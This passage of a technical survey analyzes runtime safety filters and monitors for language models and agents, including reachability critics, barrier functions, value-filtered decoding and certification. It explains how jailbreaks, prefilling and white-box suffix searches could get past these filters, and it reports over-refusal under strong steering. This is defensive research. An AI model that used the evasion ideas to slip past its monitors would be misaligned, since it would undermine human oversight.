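Reinforcement learning usually solves such an equation by guessing the values and repeatedly replacing each guess with the right-hand side, which can go wrong here. For a parked car with a margin of 0.5, the equation becomes V = min{0.5, V}, and every number up to 0.5 satisfies it. Researchers therefore use a discounted version:

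V(s(t)) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s(t)) + γ · min{ ℓ(s(t)), V(s(t+1)) }.

With γ below 1, the only solution for the parked car is 0.5.

Suppose a response has four tokens, with margins 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. At the last token, the score equals the margin, −0.2. At the third, with γ = 0.9, the score is 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · (−0.2) = −0.17. The earlier scores are computed the same way.

| Token | Margin | Sum of margins from here on | V without discounting | V with γ = 0.9 |
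|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The sum is still positive at the second token, but both versions of V are negative from the start.

Discounting limits how early the warning can come. If the margin had been 0.4 for a long stretch before these four tokens, the score would turn negative only four tokens before the harmful one with γ = 0.9, and about 40 tokens before it with γ = 0.99.

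### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal call their method BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube. They compute the margin using a classifier for offensive language that its developers trained on about 58 million tweets. The classifier estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 − c. A polite recipe for a poison would therefore have a positive margin.

A small network learns to predict V from the layer-20 hidden state of the latest token. Its training data comes from each language model's responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection covering 14 kinds of harm. One version of the network learns only the margin of the finished text. The other starts from the first version's weights and learns the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99.

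These responses came from models running without steering, so the states with positive scores approximate a closed-loop safe set for greedy generation. Karnik and Bansal's steering often prevents harm from low-scoring states, even though they describe that harm as inevitable.

For Llama-2-7B, the recursive version flagged 98.5% of the responses that turned out offensive, but also 25.0% of those that didn't. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and 16.1%. Two earlier control-based methods were much less useful because SAP flagged nearly everything and RE-Control almost nothing. About 14% of Llama's responses to BeaverTails prompts are offensive, so with a 25% false alarm rate, roughly six in ten of the recursive version's alarms would be false.

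Karnik and Bansal report that the recursive version warns 7–10 tokens in advance on average. But their supporting figures are the average position of the first flagged token, which ranges from 7.4 to 12.3 across the five models, not the distance from the warning to the offensive text. A monitor that flagged every response at its first token would do best on this measure. Their examples do include real advance warnings, such as one during a story about a footballer in a restaurant, before another man insults him.

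When the score falls to a threshold α or below, the software samples vectors of length at most R, adds each to the hidden state and keeps the one that gives the highest score. The table shows results for prompts that led to offensive responses without steering. Coherence is the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Inoffensive with the better earlier method | Inoffensive with BRT-Align | Coherence with SAP | Coherence with BRT-Align |
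|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4% | 84.8% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.4% | 73.1% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0% | 69.4% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4% | 67.4% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

In a single training run, the share of offensive responses across all prompts fell from 8.0% to 3.2% for Qwen but only from 1.9% to 1.7% for gpt-oss. Llama took 0.9 seconds per response with this steering method, compared with 1.7 with SAP and 5.8 with RE-Control.

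The gains are large, but the same classifier supplied the training margins and scored the results, so some of the gains could come from text that it wrongly accepts. In one example, steering replaced Llama's disturbing question about an abused child with a question about how you would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm. The new text is inoffensive but makes little sense as an answer.

The filter is "least restrictive" only about when it intervenes. Once it does, it selects the vector with the highest score rather than the smallest sufficient change. For Qwen, that vector could have a length of up to 100, while the longest layer-20 hidden state had a length of 80.

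Such large changes may also produce hidden states unlike any in the network's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates then favors those the network overrates. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a similar problem in robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. In one simulation, the training data never showed a car entering a certain danger zone. When the planner tried a route into it, the model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place, and the safety score came out too high.

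Seo and colleagues train several predictors and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure in itself, so the robot also avoids states that its model doesn't cover. BRT-Align has no such check.

### When refusing to act causes the failure

The guardrails of Pandya and colleagues estimate a different value, which assumes that the system will do its best to avoid failure:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

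A negative score now means the state is outside the viability kernel. This adds little for an ordinary chat response but is useful for agents, whose situation may keep getting worse while they do nothing.

ReGuard is a guardrail fine-tuned from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It scores each proposed action and replaces the action with its own if the score is too low. Each step of its lookahead is a complete action, such as a turn of the wheel, rather than a single token.

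In the main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, the model reads a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. With ReGuard driving the whole way, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A controller with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting and without special training, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%.

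ReGuard errs in the opposite direction from BRT-Align. It accepted 99% of the actions after which its fallback could still keep the car safe, but flagged only 56% of the actions after which the fallback couldn't. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates how well its fallback can recover.

They compared it with a version of the Llama Guard classifier trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This classifier stopped the agent when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because each stop ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving after the agent stopped. The car reached the goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a fallback driver didn't help much, because a warning one step before a crash usually came too late.

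In the shopping test, an agent must bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. In one case, it can remove at most five items and has to choose five of the most expensive. Refusing to touch this cart causes a failure because the total stays over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, and the Llama model that ReGuard was built on succeeded with five. With only eight carts, the difference between ReGuard and the Llama model could easily be chance.

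In a third test, the model advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard intervened at 62.1% of the steps, and the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% while the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. But ReGuard's prompt included the correct maneuver, so the test shows how well ReGuard times and words its advice, not whether it can work out what the driver should do.

Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of an action. Such simulators exist for driving but are much harder to build for most of the work people give to agents.

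### Filtering tokens by the chance of a safe ending

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability instead of a margin. Its V(s) is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues from prefix s. When safety is judged only on finished text, V(s) is 1 minus the hitting probability.

The filter allows a token y only if V(s, y) is at least a threshold c, and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to 1. In the invented chain, the compliant opening has a value of 0.1, so a filter with c = 0.5 blocks it. If an attacker supplies that opening, the filter blocks the harmful continuation and leaves only the refusal.

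With exact values, this filter would make the closed-loop safe set, where V ≥ c, forward invariant, which an unfiltered sampler can't do. The value of a prefix is the average over its possible next tokens, so at least one next token must have a value at least as high as the current one. Once a prefix has a value of at least c, there is therefore always an allowed token, and the filter never lets the response leave the set.

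Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on average, and that its chance of a safe ending never falls below c. Exact values of V would guarantee much more. A finished response has a value of exactly 0 or 1, so a filter with any threshold above zero would never let an unsafe response finish. The result therefore depends heavily on the critic, the network that estimates V, because an exact critic would have to judge every finished response perfectly.

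They also limit how often an exact filter disturbs a response that would have been safe anyway. Among responses that end safely, the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, form a martingale, and a martingale that can't be negative rarely grows to many times its starting value. If p is the chance of a safe response to a given prompt, the chance of a needless intervention is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this is about 11%.

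A learned critic can break both results. Einbinder and colleagues use conformal calibration to restore the guarantee on needless interventions. They record the critic's lowest score along each response in a separate set of safe responses, then set c so that only a chosen share α of these scores falls below it. A new safe response then triggers the filter with probability at most α. This bound holds however inaccurate the critic is, provided that the new responses are statistically exchangeable with the calibration set.

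So the guarantee that still holds with a learned critic protects safe responses from the filter, but it doesn't limit how many harmful responses get through. Even a critic that gave random scores would satisfy it.

In the experiments, the critic is a small network that reads the model's hidden states. The researchers trained it on 16 to 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a Llama model labeled each finished response safe or unsafe. The critic's average score over the first quarter of a response identified about 78% of the responses that ended up unsafe on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 70% on HH-RLHF and 53% on BeaverTails. These figures measure advance warning more directly than the position of the first flag.

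| Dataset | Safe without the filter | Safe with the filter | Permitted share of safe responses disturbed (α) | Safe with heavy noise in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% | 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% | 89.5% |

The filter clearly improves safety, but at these settings it may change around half or more of the responses that didn't need changing. A changed response isn't necessarily worse, and the filtered responses stayed closer to the model's unfiltered responses than those from competing methods did.

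For the last column, the researchers added random noise to the scores with twice the standard deviation of the scores. The filter tolerated this surprisingly well, probably in part because the noise was different at every token, so much of it canceled out over a response. An error that always favors the same harmful text wouldn't cancel out.

The filter sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, which couldn't happen with exact values. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the original model declined and suggested reading about their history. The filtered response also began by declining, but then started to describe how one is made.

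The filter also needs an acceptable token among its samples. It draws up to 40 candidates and, if none passes, takes the one with the highest score. In the invented chain, the refusal has a probability of 0.1 after the compliant opening, so 40 draws would miss it only 1.5% of the time. With a probability of 0.001, they would miss it 96% of the time. In the experiments, the fallback was usually rare, but its rate reached 68% on HH-RLHF with α at 85%.

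### InferenceGuard's budget for harm

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, again define safety by a sum. Each token has a safety cost of zero or more, and a response counts as safe if its total cost stays within a budget. With a budget of 10 and no discounting, a response with one token of cost 9 is safe if every other token has a cost of zero, but 40 tokens of cost 0.3 each exceed the budget. This definition suits harm that builds up gradually better than harm from a single dangerous sentence, unless that sentence alone exceeds the budget.

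The paper's method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining budget to the state and assigns an infinite penalty to running out. A policy with any chance of running out therefore has an infinite expected penalty, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability 1, which is what "almost surely" means in the title.

The theorem assumes that some policy always stays within the budget and that the software has found the optimal one. It also assumes that the hidden states contain everything needed to predict costs and next states. The working system replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and searches over partial responses, keeping those with the best scores. A critic trained on the original model's responses estimates whether a response will stay within the budget, and the theorem does not bound that critic's errors.

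On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety. Both were the best results among the methods compared. But about 9% of Alpaca's responses exceeded the budget, so the system doesn't achieve the theorem's guarantee in practice. The 100% result on the test prompts doesn't show that Beaver's probability of exceeding the budget is zero.

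### SafetyDrift's estimated chain for agents

For agents, estimating a small Markov chain directly from past behavior may be enough. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. An agent might read customer emails, save notes and then email a summary to the team, with no single step looking dangerous.

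The agent's state has three parts: the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into five levels of risk: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Counting the moves between levels gives a transition matrix P, and Pʰ gives the chance of a violation within h steps. From the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3% over all tasks, 85.1% in communication tasks, and below 5% in system administration and debugging.

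In this chain, every agent eventually commits a violation, but only because the chain has no state for finishing a task safely. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a limited horizon because real agents finish and stop.

The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted risk for that type of task passes a threshold. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 of the 38 violations and raised false alarms in 13 of the 34 safe runs.

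However, the type of task may explain almost all of this success. Every communication run ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling runs, compared with 3–4% of the others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started would therefore catch 97% of the violations, with false alarms in 12% of the safe runs. The monitor caught 94.7%, with false alarms in 11.8%, so the results don't show that tracking the agent's state adds anything beyond knowing the type of task.

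The violation labels are also rough. They depend mainly on which tools the agent used and which files it read, so an agent that removed all the private details before sending an email could still count as having leaked them.

The chain is also an approximation, because a statistical test rejected its assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Using the last three levels raised the accuracy of next-level predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%. Using the last two did not change how many violations the monitor caught.

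### Has anyone attacked these filters?

None of the five systems was tested against prefilling or against an attacker who knows how the filter works. Karnik and Bansal used UltraSafety, a fixed set of 3,000 jailbreak prompts, but scored the responses only for offensive language. Even without steering, 96% to 99.6% of the responses passed, though some of them may have given dangerous instructions in inoffensive language. Karnik and Bansal leave adaptive attackers to future work, as Ji and colleagues do with jailbreaks in general.

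An attacker who knows the critic's weights could search for a suffix that keeps the score high while the text becomes harmful. The adapted version of GCG did something similar by searching for suffixes that suppress the reset token. The random noise in the experiments by Einbinder and colleagues does not test this kind of attack, because the attacker would look for errors that all make the score too high.

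After a long harmful prefill, these critics may also misjudge which next tokens lead back to safety, even if they correctly identify the opening as harmful. They were trained on responses that the models generated themselves, which seldom include a long harmful opening followed by a recovery. The probes that Zhang and colleagues read at an inserted header detected nearly every long prefill, but they only had to identify harm that was already in the text.

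## What do control barrier functions guarantee for a language model?

A control barrier function is a safety score with a limit on how fast it may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as the score approaches zero. If every step stays within the limit, the score can't drop below zero. Unlike the critics in the previous section, this method doesn't need to forecast how a response will turn out. Engineers use these functions to keep robots and vehicles away from obstacles, and since 2024 several research groups have applied them to language models. Some of their theorems are about the text that a model writes, while others are about a simplified picture of the network.

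### The barrier condition

Let b be a score that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the simplest barrier condition is

b′ ≥ −α · b,

where b′ is the score's rate of change and α is a positive number. The derivative of e^(αt) · b is e^(αt) · (b′ + αb), and the condition keeps this at zero or above. So e^(αt) · b never decreases, which means that

b(t) ≥ b(0) · e^(−αt).

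A score that starts at or above zero therefore stays there, so the safe set is forward invariant. At the boundary, where b is zero, the condition reduces to Nagumo's requirement that the system not move outward. Inside the set, it also makes the system slow down as it approaches the boundary.

A score qualifies as a control barrier function only if an action that satisfies the condition is always available. The car's distance from the wall doesn't qualify, because braking affects the speed first and the distance only later. For example, if α is 0.5 per second and the car is 30 m away, the distance may shrink by at most 15 m/s, but a car going 20 m/s can't slow to that speed instantly. The distance minus the stopping distance does qualify, since full braking keeps it constant.

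For text, the condition becomes

b(s(t+1)) ≥ γ · b(s(t)),

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the score that each new token must preserve. With γ = 0.8, a response with a score of 0.8 may lose 20% of its score per token. The score is then at least 0.64 after one token, about 0.09 after ten and about 0.001 after thirty. The response is still safe, but it may be so close to the boundary that a small error in the score would matter.

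With γ = 0, the condition only requires that the next score not be negative, which is how a plain blocklist works. The blocklist makes the same set invariant as a higher γ does. A car must slow down early because it has momentum, but text can stop at any token. If the score is accurate, a higher γ keeps the response further from the boundary without strengthening the guarantee that it stays inside the set.

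The condition also applies when prefilling starts the response outside the safe set. If the score is −0.5 and γ is 0.8, the next score must be at least −0.4, and the score after ten tokens must be at least about −0.05. The response must move toward the safe set but never has to reach it. With γ = 0, it would have to reach the safe set in one token, and there may be no token that achieves this.

### What counts as time, and what does the controller change?

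*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies the condition to the response as it grows token by token. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) applies it inside the network, treating each layer as a time step. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on that approach with a "barrier Lyapunov filter". BarrierSteer (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) steers the model's hidden states from one token to the next. It most closely resembles the safety polytope, or SaP (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). Karnik and Bansal compared their reachability method with SaP.

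| Method | What counts as time | What the controller changes | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-LLM | Tokens of the response | Next-token probabilities | The text so far |
| First-token control | Layers of the network | The first token's vector | The last token's vector |
| Barrier Lyapunov filter | Layers of the network | The first token's vector | The last token's vector |
| Safety polytope | Nothing, since it corrects each state separately | A hidden state | That hidden state |
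| BarrierSteer | Tokens of the response | A hidden state | That hidden state |

### Filtering the next token

Starting with the most likely token, CBF-LLM adds each candidate to the text, computes the new score and sets the candidate's probability to zero if the score fails the condition. It stops when it has found 30 allowed tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from them.

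Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) present a fuller version of the work in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*. They prove that rescaling the probabilities of all the allowed tokens by the same factor is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that rules out every forbidden token. If the allowed tokens had a combined probability A before rescaling, the divergence is −ln A, which is about 0.1 when A is 90% and 4.6 when A is 1%. The theorem covers one token at a time, so the change to the whole response may not be the smallest possible.

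The proof assumes that an allowed token exists. This is always true in the filter that Einbinder and colleagues designed, but a classifier's score could fall after every token in the vocabulary. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do if it finds fewer than 30 allowed tokens. One remedy would be to backtrack and try a different path. *RBCBF* combines barrier control with this kind of rollback and treats a violation at the end of a response as risk that built up along the prefix.

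Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on sentiment rather than harm. A small classifier gives each text a probability of being positive, neutral or negative, and the score is the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. Llama 3 8B continued "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" for 30 tokens, 100 times with each filter. The blocklist rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per response, while the barrier filter rejected 138 at γ = 0.2 and 162 at γ = 0.7. They concluded that a barrier needs fewer interventions than a blocklist.

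The later experiment doesn't clearly support this conclusion. It used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because the unfiltered model continued them with text that wasn't positive. GPT-5-mini rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Rejected tokens per response | Naturalness | Positivity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
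| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The blocklist did about as well as the barrier at every setting except γ = 1, which does not allow the score to fall. That setting produced much more positive text, but one response ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely #fun #easter".

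Checking every token can also block good text, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which starts unkindly but is kind as a whole. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tried checking three tokens at a time. With two candidates per step, none of the filtered responses were non-positive, compared with 30% when the software took the better of two candidates. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive responses. When checking three tokens at a time, the guarantee holds only at the end of each group, so the text may leave the safe set in between.

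The score is the weakest part. Miyaoka and Inoue note that the sentiment classifier was trained on whole texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". It can also misjudge complete sentences, such as "The world is too great and your work is too tiny," a continuation that passed the 2024 blocklist.

### Steering the first token through the layers

The first-token method acts on the hidden states, before the model has any next-token probabilities to filter. It treats each token's vector as a point that moves from layer to layer. Silvestre and colleagues replace the separate layers with continuous motion and let a controller move the first token's vector freely. The score is a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity of the text that the last vector would lead to.

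The controller faces the same difficulty as a driver whose brakes affect speed before distance. Moving the first token changes how attention pulls on the last token, so it changes the last token's velocity before its position. Silvestre and colleagues therefore use a second score,

c = b′ + α · b.

As long as c isn't negative, b satisfies the barrier condition. The controller can influence c directly, so it applies a barrier condition to c as well: c′ ≥ −α₁ · c. Both scores must start at zero or above.

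They prove that the controller can always satisfy this condition under two main assumptions. First, the toxicity score has a nonzero slope everywhere except possibly well inside the safe set, so there is a direction in which toxicity falls. Second, moving the first token can push the last token in any direction. They show that the second assumption holds for almost all attention matrices (the exceptions have zero volume among all possible matrices).

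"Almost all" is weaker than it sounds because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the result considers each state and depth separately, and different states may have different exceptions. Attention heads in real models also normally use low-rank matrices, which have zero volume among all matrices, so all of them could be exceptions. A real model may still have the required property, but someone has to check it.

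The guarantee also lasts for only one pass through the network. After the model chooses a token, a new pass begins with a longer text and a new toxicity function, and the theorem does not ensure that this pass starts in the safe set. A lasting refusal requires the set to be invariant across the tokens of the response, not only across the layers within each pass.

Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments.

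### The barrier Lyapunov filter

An ordinary barrier allows the score to drift toward zero, as in the example that fell from 0.8 to 0.09. Singh and colleagues instead keep the score above a margin ε. They use a penalty that becomes infinite at the margin, such as

V(b) = ln( b / (b − ε) ).

The filter also has a target level, b*, which is higher than ε. Whenever the score is below the target, the penalty's excess over V(b*) must shrink at least exponentially. This is equivalent to a minimum rate of change for the score:

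b′ ≥ β · (V(b) − V(b*)) / |V′(b)|,

where β sets how fast the score must recover.

In their simulation, ε is 0.1, b* is 0.3 and β is 2. At a score of 0.2, V is 0.69 and V(b*) is 0.41, so the score must rise by at least 0.12 per unit of time. At 0.3 it must not fall, and at 0.4 it can fall by up to 0.28 per unit of time. An ordinary barrier would let the score fall in all three cases.

Singh and colleagues prove that if the score starts above the margin and is already changing at the required rate, it never drops below its starting value or b*, whichever is lower. The theorem doesn't cover a response that starts at 0.2 and is getting worse, or one that starts outside the safe set, so it doesn't show that the filter could rescue a response after a harmful prefill.

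The controller finds its action by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. Let u₀ be the intended movement of the first token, a the effect of such movements on c′, and r the amount by which c′ would otherwise fall short of what the filter requires. The smallest sufficient correction gives

u = u₀ + max(0, r/‖a‖²) · a.

If r is 0.2, the correction has length 2 when a has length 0.1, and length 200 when a has length 0.001. The theorem allows corrections of any size, and Singh and colleagues make no guarantee for a controller whose corrections are limited in size.

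Their simulated transformer has two tokens, each a point on a circle, and one attention head. Over 150 runs without disturbances, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary second-order barrier. The score never fell below zero with either filter. The new filter violated its margin in 1.3% of the runs, perhaps because the simulation moves in small steps while the theorem assumes continuous control. It also used about 56 times as much control effort.

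An adversarial disturbance to the first token's movement made both filters fail more often. At a strength of 0.1, the score went below zero in 55% of runs with the ordinary barrier and 18% with the new filter. At 0.2, the figures were 78% and 65%. The margin reduced failures at both strengths, but by much less at 0.2.

Singh and colleagues state clearly that their model leaves out separate layers, rounding, random sampling and causal masking, the rule that a token can use only the tokens before it. (Silvestre and colleagues state that their own result also holds with masking.) The toxicity score must be smooth, and many classifiers are not. A margin is useful in practice because it can absorb the error from using a smooth substitute. If the substitute is always within 0.03 of the real classifier, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute leaves a margin of at least 0.07 on the real one. Singh and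 colleagues make no claim about the safety of real language models.

### Steering hidden states

SaP and BarrierSteer work on real networks. As Tran and colleagues describe it, SaP converts a hidden state into 16,384 features, most of them zero, then learns 30 linear constraints on these features. Together, the constraints enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides. If a state is outside the region, the software uses up to 100 steps of gradient descent to search for a nearby state that violates the constraints less.

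BarrierSteer replaces the flat sides with curved ones. By default, it trains four small neural networks that each score the layer-20 hidden state. They are trained to give safe states four nonnegative scores and unsafe states at least one negative score. Every token of a harmful response is labeled unsafe in training, even its polite opening, so the scores should forecast harm to some extent, like the reachability values in the previous section.

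When a score is negative, BarrierSteer looks at how the hidden state changed since the previous token and finds the closest change that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose the state is a single number, equal to its own score, and α is 0.1. If the state goes from 0.3 to −0.5, the condition requires an increase of at least 0.05 instead, so BarrierSteer sets the state to 0.35. If the state goes from −1 to −0.5, the increase is already large enough, so BarrierSteer leaves the state at −0.5, even though it is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

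To handle several scores at once, they combine them into one:

B = −(1/κ) · ln( Σ e^(−κ·b) ).

B is never higher than the lowest individual score, so a nonnegative B means that all the constraints hold. Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition for B if the hidden state moves exactly as the controller directs. In a real model it doesn't, because the remaining layers process the corrected state, the software samples a token, and the network computes a new hidden state, which could be anywhere. The theorem therefore implies little about the next token, and Tran and colleagues explicitly deny that it gives a worst-case guarantee for text.

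### How well does BarrierSteer work?

Tran and colleagues trained the scores on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them on 80 others. They used the same nine kinds of attack in training and testing: six automated prompt searches, including GCG and AutoDAN, plus human-written jailbreaks, persuasion and plain requests. A tenth attack, used only in testing, adapts its prompts to the defended model. The table gives results before and after adding BarrierSteer.

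| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Refused on XSTest | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
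| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all attacks of the types it was trained on, even for new requests. With SaP, these attacks still succeeded between 5.4% and 23.9% of the time, and SaP gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. BarrierSteer did better against the adaptive attack, but its result for Gemma had a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs. None of the nine training attacks used prefilling, so the experiments don't show how BarrierSteer would handle a long harmful opening.

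Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half under BarrierSteer. SaP caused nearly the same drop, as did BarrierSteer at a tenth of its usual strength. The drop may therefore come from how the software edits Qwen's hidden states rather than from the barrier.

The results depend heavily on α. Tran and colleagues state that their main results use α = 0.01, but for three of the four models the numbers match their results for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61.3% of the time against Ministral and 73.0% against Gemma, which is no better than Gemma without a defense. At α = 1, the attack succeeded 2.7% of the time against Qwen, but Qwen then refused 76.9% of the harmless XSTest prompts and its MMLU score fell to 37.8%.

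This also casts doubt on a result about combining constraints. The researchers trained a separate score for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them in Qwen, which cut harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%. They used α = 1 and didn't report how often this version refused harmless requests. They also set κ to 0.01, which means that when all 14 scores are equal, B is lower than each of them by ln(14)/κ, or about 264. B is negative unless at least one score reaches 264, so the safe set in the theorem may well be empty. The low rate of harmful responses may come from very strong steering rather than from keeping the model inside a safe set.

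The same classifier labeled the training responses and judged the results, as in Karnik and Bansal's experiments. But the steering seems to do more than detect danger. When the researchers used the learned scores only to decide when to apply a fixed correction, the nine attacks still succeeded against Gemma 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the correction.

BarrierSteer is also fast because it computes the correction with a formula. It took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen, compared with 191 for SaP. Answering a set of plain harmful requests took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, 102 with SaP and 35 with no defense.

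### Which theorem is about the text itself?

Only the guarantee for CBF-LLM applies directly to generated text. The guarantee treats the text itself as the state, allows random sampling, and covers every step of the response. CBF-LLM achieves strict invariance, which ordinary sampling rules out, by removing every token that would break the barrier condition. The guarantee holds only if the text starts with a nonnegative score and an allowed token exists at each step.

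Even this guarantee applies only to the classifier's score. If the classifier wrongly accepts a set of bomb instructions, the filter will let them through without violating the theorem. Filtering can also make the classifier's mistakes more common in the output, because when a model strongly favors a harmful answer, the filter removes the wordings that the classifier flags and leaves the ones it misses.

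The theorems about the first token, including the one with a margin, concern a score inside an idealized transformer during a single pass. BarrierSteer's theorem concerns a score inside a real network but relies on a simplified account of how the network's hidden states change. The method's low attack success rates are experimental evidence whose strength doesn't depend on the theorem.

Miyaoka and Inoue have so far tested only whether the token filter keeps text positive. A more direct test for refusals would use a good harm classifier in the filter and start generation from harmful prefills. It would count both how often harmful text gets through and how often no allowed token exists.

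## Can anyone certify that a response will stay safe to its end?

A token filter can keep a classifier's score above zero, but it does so by changing what the model writes. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and try to prove how often it fails, which is now possible for short responses to particular prompts. For a response of several hundred tokens, plain sampling is still the only practical way to get a useful upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound applies only to prompts like the ones tested.

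### What must a certificate name?

Let h(s) again be the hitting probability of prefix s. A certificate is a claim that

h(s) ≤ ε for every s in S.

A certificate that a response will stay safe to its end has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model's exact weights, the set S of prompts or starting prefixes, the decoding rule, the maximum length, the judge and the permitted failure probability ε. If the evidence comes from random samples, the certificate also needs a confidence level.

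For example, a certificate might state that at temperature 1, a particular version of Llama has at most a 0.1% chance of writing something that Llama Guard flags in the first 500 tokens of its response to any of 200 listed prompts. This claim doesn't cover later tokens, other prompts or a fine-tuned copy of the model.

Paraphrasing a question can greatly change the chance that a model answers it. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.02% chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model paraphrase the question 25 times, without trying to write a jailbreak, and the highest estimate for any paraphrase was 45%.

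### Too many responses to check

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible responses of length L. For a vocabulary of 131,072, that is about 10⁸² responses of 16 tokens and 10⁶⁵⁵ of 128 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues point out that this number doesn't depend on the model's parameter count, so a smaller model with the same vocabulary has just as many responses to check.

A simpler probabilistic machine would be easier to verify than the network, but it may be hard to establish that such a machine closely matches the network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a test of whether a model's distribution is close to that of a simpler machine, and the number of samples the test needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts up to a length limit.

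Nearly all of these responses are gibberish with almost no probability, so a verifier can check the likely ones and treat the rest as unknown.

### How BEAVER narrows the range

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a verifier. It builds a tree of partial responses, called a token trie, in which each branch adds one token. The ends of the branches, called the frontier, are each safe, harmful or unresolved, and their probabilities always add up to 1.

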